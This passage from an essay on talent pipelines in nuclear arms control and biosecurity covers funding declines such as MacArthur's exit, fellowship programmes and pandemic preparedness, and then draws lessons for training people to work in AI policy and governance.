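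Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes a gradual exit, with $30 million in closing grants over three years. MacArthur also gave Stanford $1 million in 2021 to endow one nuclear policy fellow every two years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation*. An endowment can usually pay out about 4.5 per cent a year, which would give each fellow about $90,000. At the same payout rate, endowing an annual Horizon class of 35 at $153,000 each would take nearly $120 million, so endowments can sustain a few posts but cannot replace a large annual donor.

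New donors have filled part of the gap. In April 2025, Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge committed $10.2 million over two years, mainly for research proposals (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). That is less than a third of what MacArthur had been spending each year. Government money has been no steadier. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's grant programme for university research on security and dismissed most of the staff of the US Institute of Peace.

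Good counts of the arms control workforce are scarce, so it is hard to say how far it has shrunk or aged. One indirect sign is that many of the 41 organisations where Scoville Peace Fellows have worked since 1987 have closed or shut their Washington offices. Even a well-trained fellow who wants to stay may have to leave the field because the employers have gone. Low retention in such a field would therefore reflect funding more than the quality of the fellowship.

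AI policy has the same weakness, because the main donor behind Horizon and Talos also supports some of the think tanks that hire their alumni. If that donor left, both the training and the jobs would shrink. MacArthur gave three years of closing grants, which would be a reasonable minimum to ask of any donor that large.

### Biosecurity and the pandemic

Biosecurity training is younger, and some of it grew out of arms control. Alex Stolar, a Scoville fellow in 2007, later led a State Department team with a $37 million budget to reduce biological threats abroad, according to a Stimson Center profile. The Nunn–Lugar programme expanded from nuclear weapons to disease, and its staff later helped other countries respond to Ebola and COVID-19.

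The best-known fellowship in the field is Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It has run since 2012 and is part time, for people who already work in government, science, medicine or the armed forces, so its members can usually use what they learn in their jobs.

The pandemic severely tested the field's knowledge. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre helped run an exercise in which a fictional coronavirus spread around the world. That month, an index it had helped produce ranked the United States as the best-prepared country. In early 2020 the US government's first test kits were faulty, and laboratories there could not test widely for weeks.

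The experts had foreseen the kind of disease that was coming but had overestimated how well their own government would cope. Trained staff could brief officials, model the spread and draft guidance, but they could not manufacture tests or make elected leaders follow advice. An AI adviser may likewise predict an accident correctly and find that the responsible agency lacks the equipment and authority to respond. Programmes could prepare fellows for this by having them check what an agency can actually do as well as what its plans say.

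### What carries over to AI

Some people in effective altruism compare their movement to the arms controllers. A forum post about Adler's article, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, describes the two groups as similar in many ways, and a commenter on it had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for governing military AI. The groups are alike in that both reasoned about a disaster that had not happened. But effective altruists have much less standing with officials than the arms controllers of 1960, who included physicists who had helped to build the bomb and professors whom presidents already knew.

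Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so experts who left government usually went to universities or think tanks and could be called back. Companies own the most capable AI systems and want to hire the people who understand them, so a programme modelled on the Ford Foundation's centres would lose more graduates to industry than those centres did.

A cleared official could see what the American government knew about nuclear weapons, but no clearance entitles an official to inspect an AI company's unreleased model. Carter's team produced a decisive study from a university, but a similar team studying AI would need the companies' cooperation, which would give the companies some influence over its findings.

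The other large difference is how fast the technology changes. The Soviet arsenal changed little in the six months Carter's team took, while AI companies often release new models within that time. The missile treaty also limited things that inspectors could count or measure, such as launch sites and the power of radars. Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalents in AI, and people who know how to monitor them may remain useful for longer than experts on any one model.

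The practice that carries over best to AI governance is bringing legislators and experts together before an emergency. For years, Carnegie and MacArthur paid for week-long seminars for members of Congress and scholars, and for dinners with officials, without a particular bill in mind. When the first plan failed in 1991, Hamburg needed only six days to gather the right people because they already knew one another. The new House AI caucus plans to call in experts after a serious incident. It would do better to meet them several times beforehand and have a draft bill ready.
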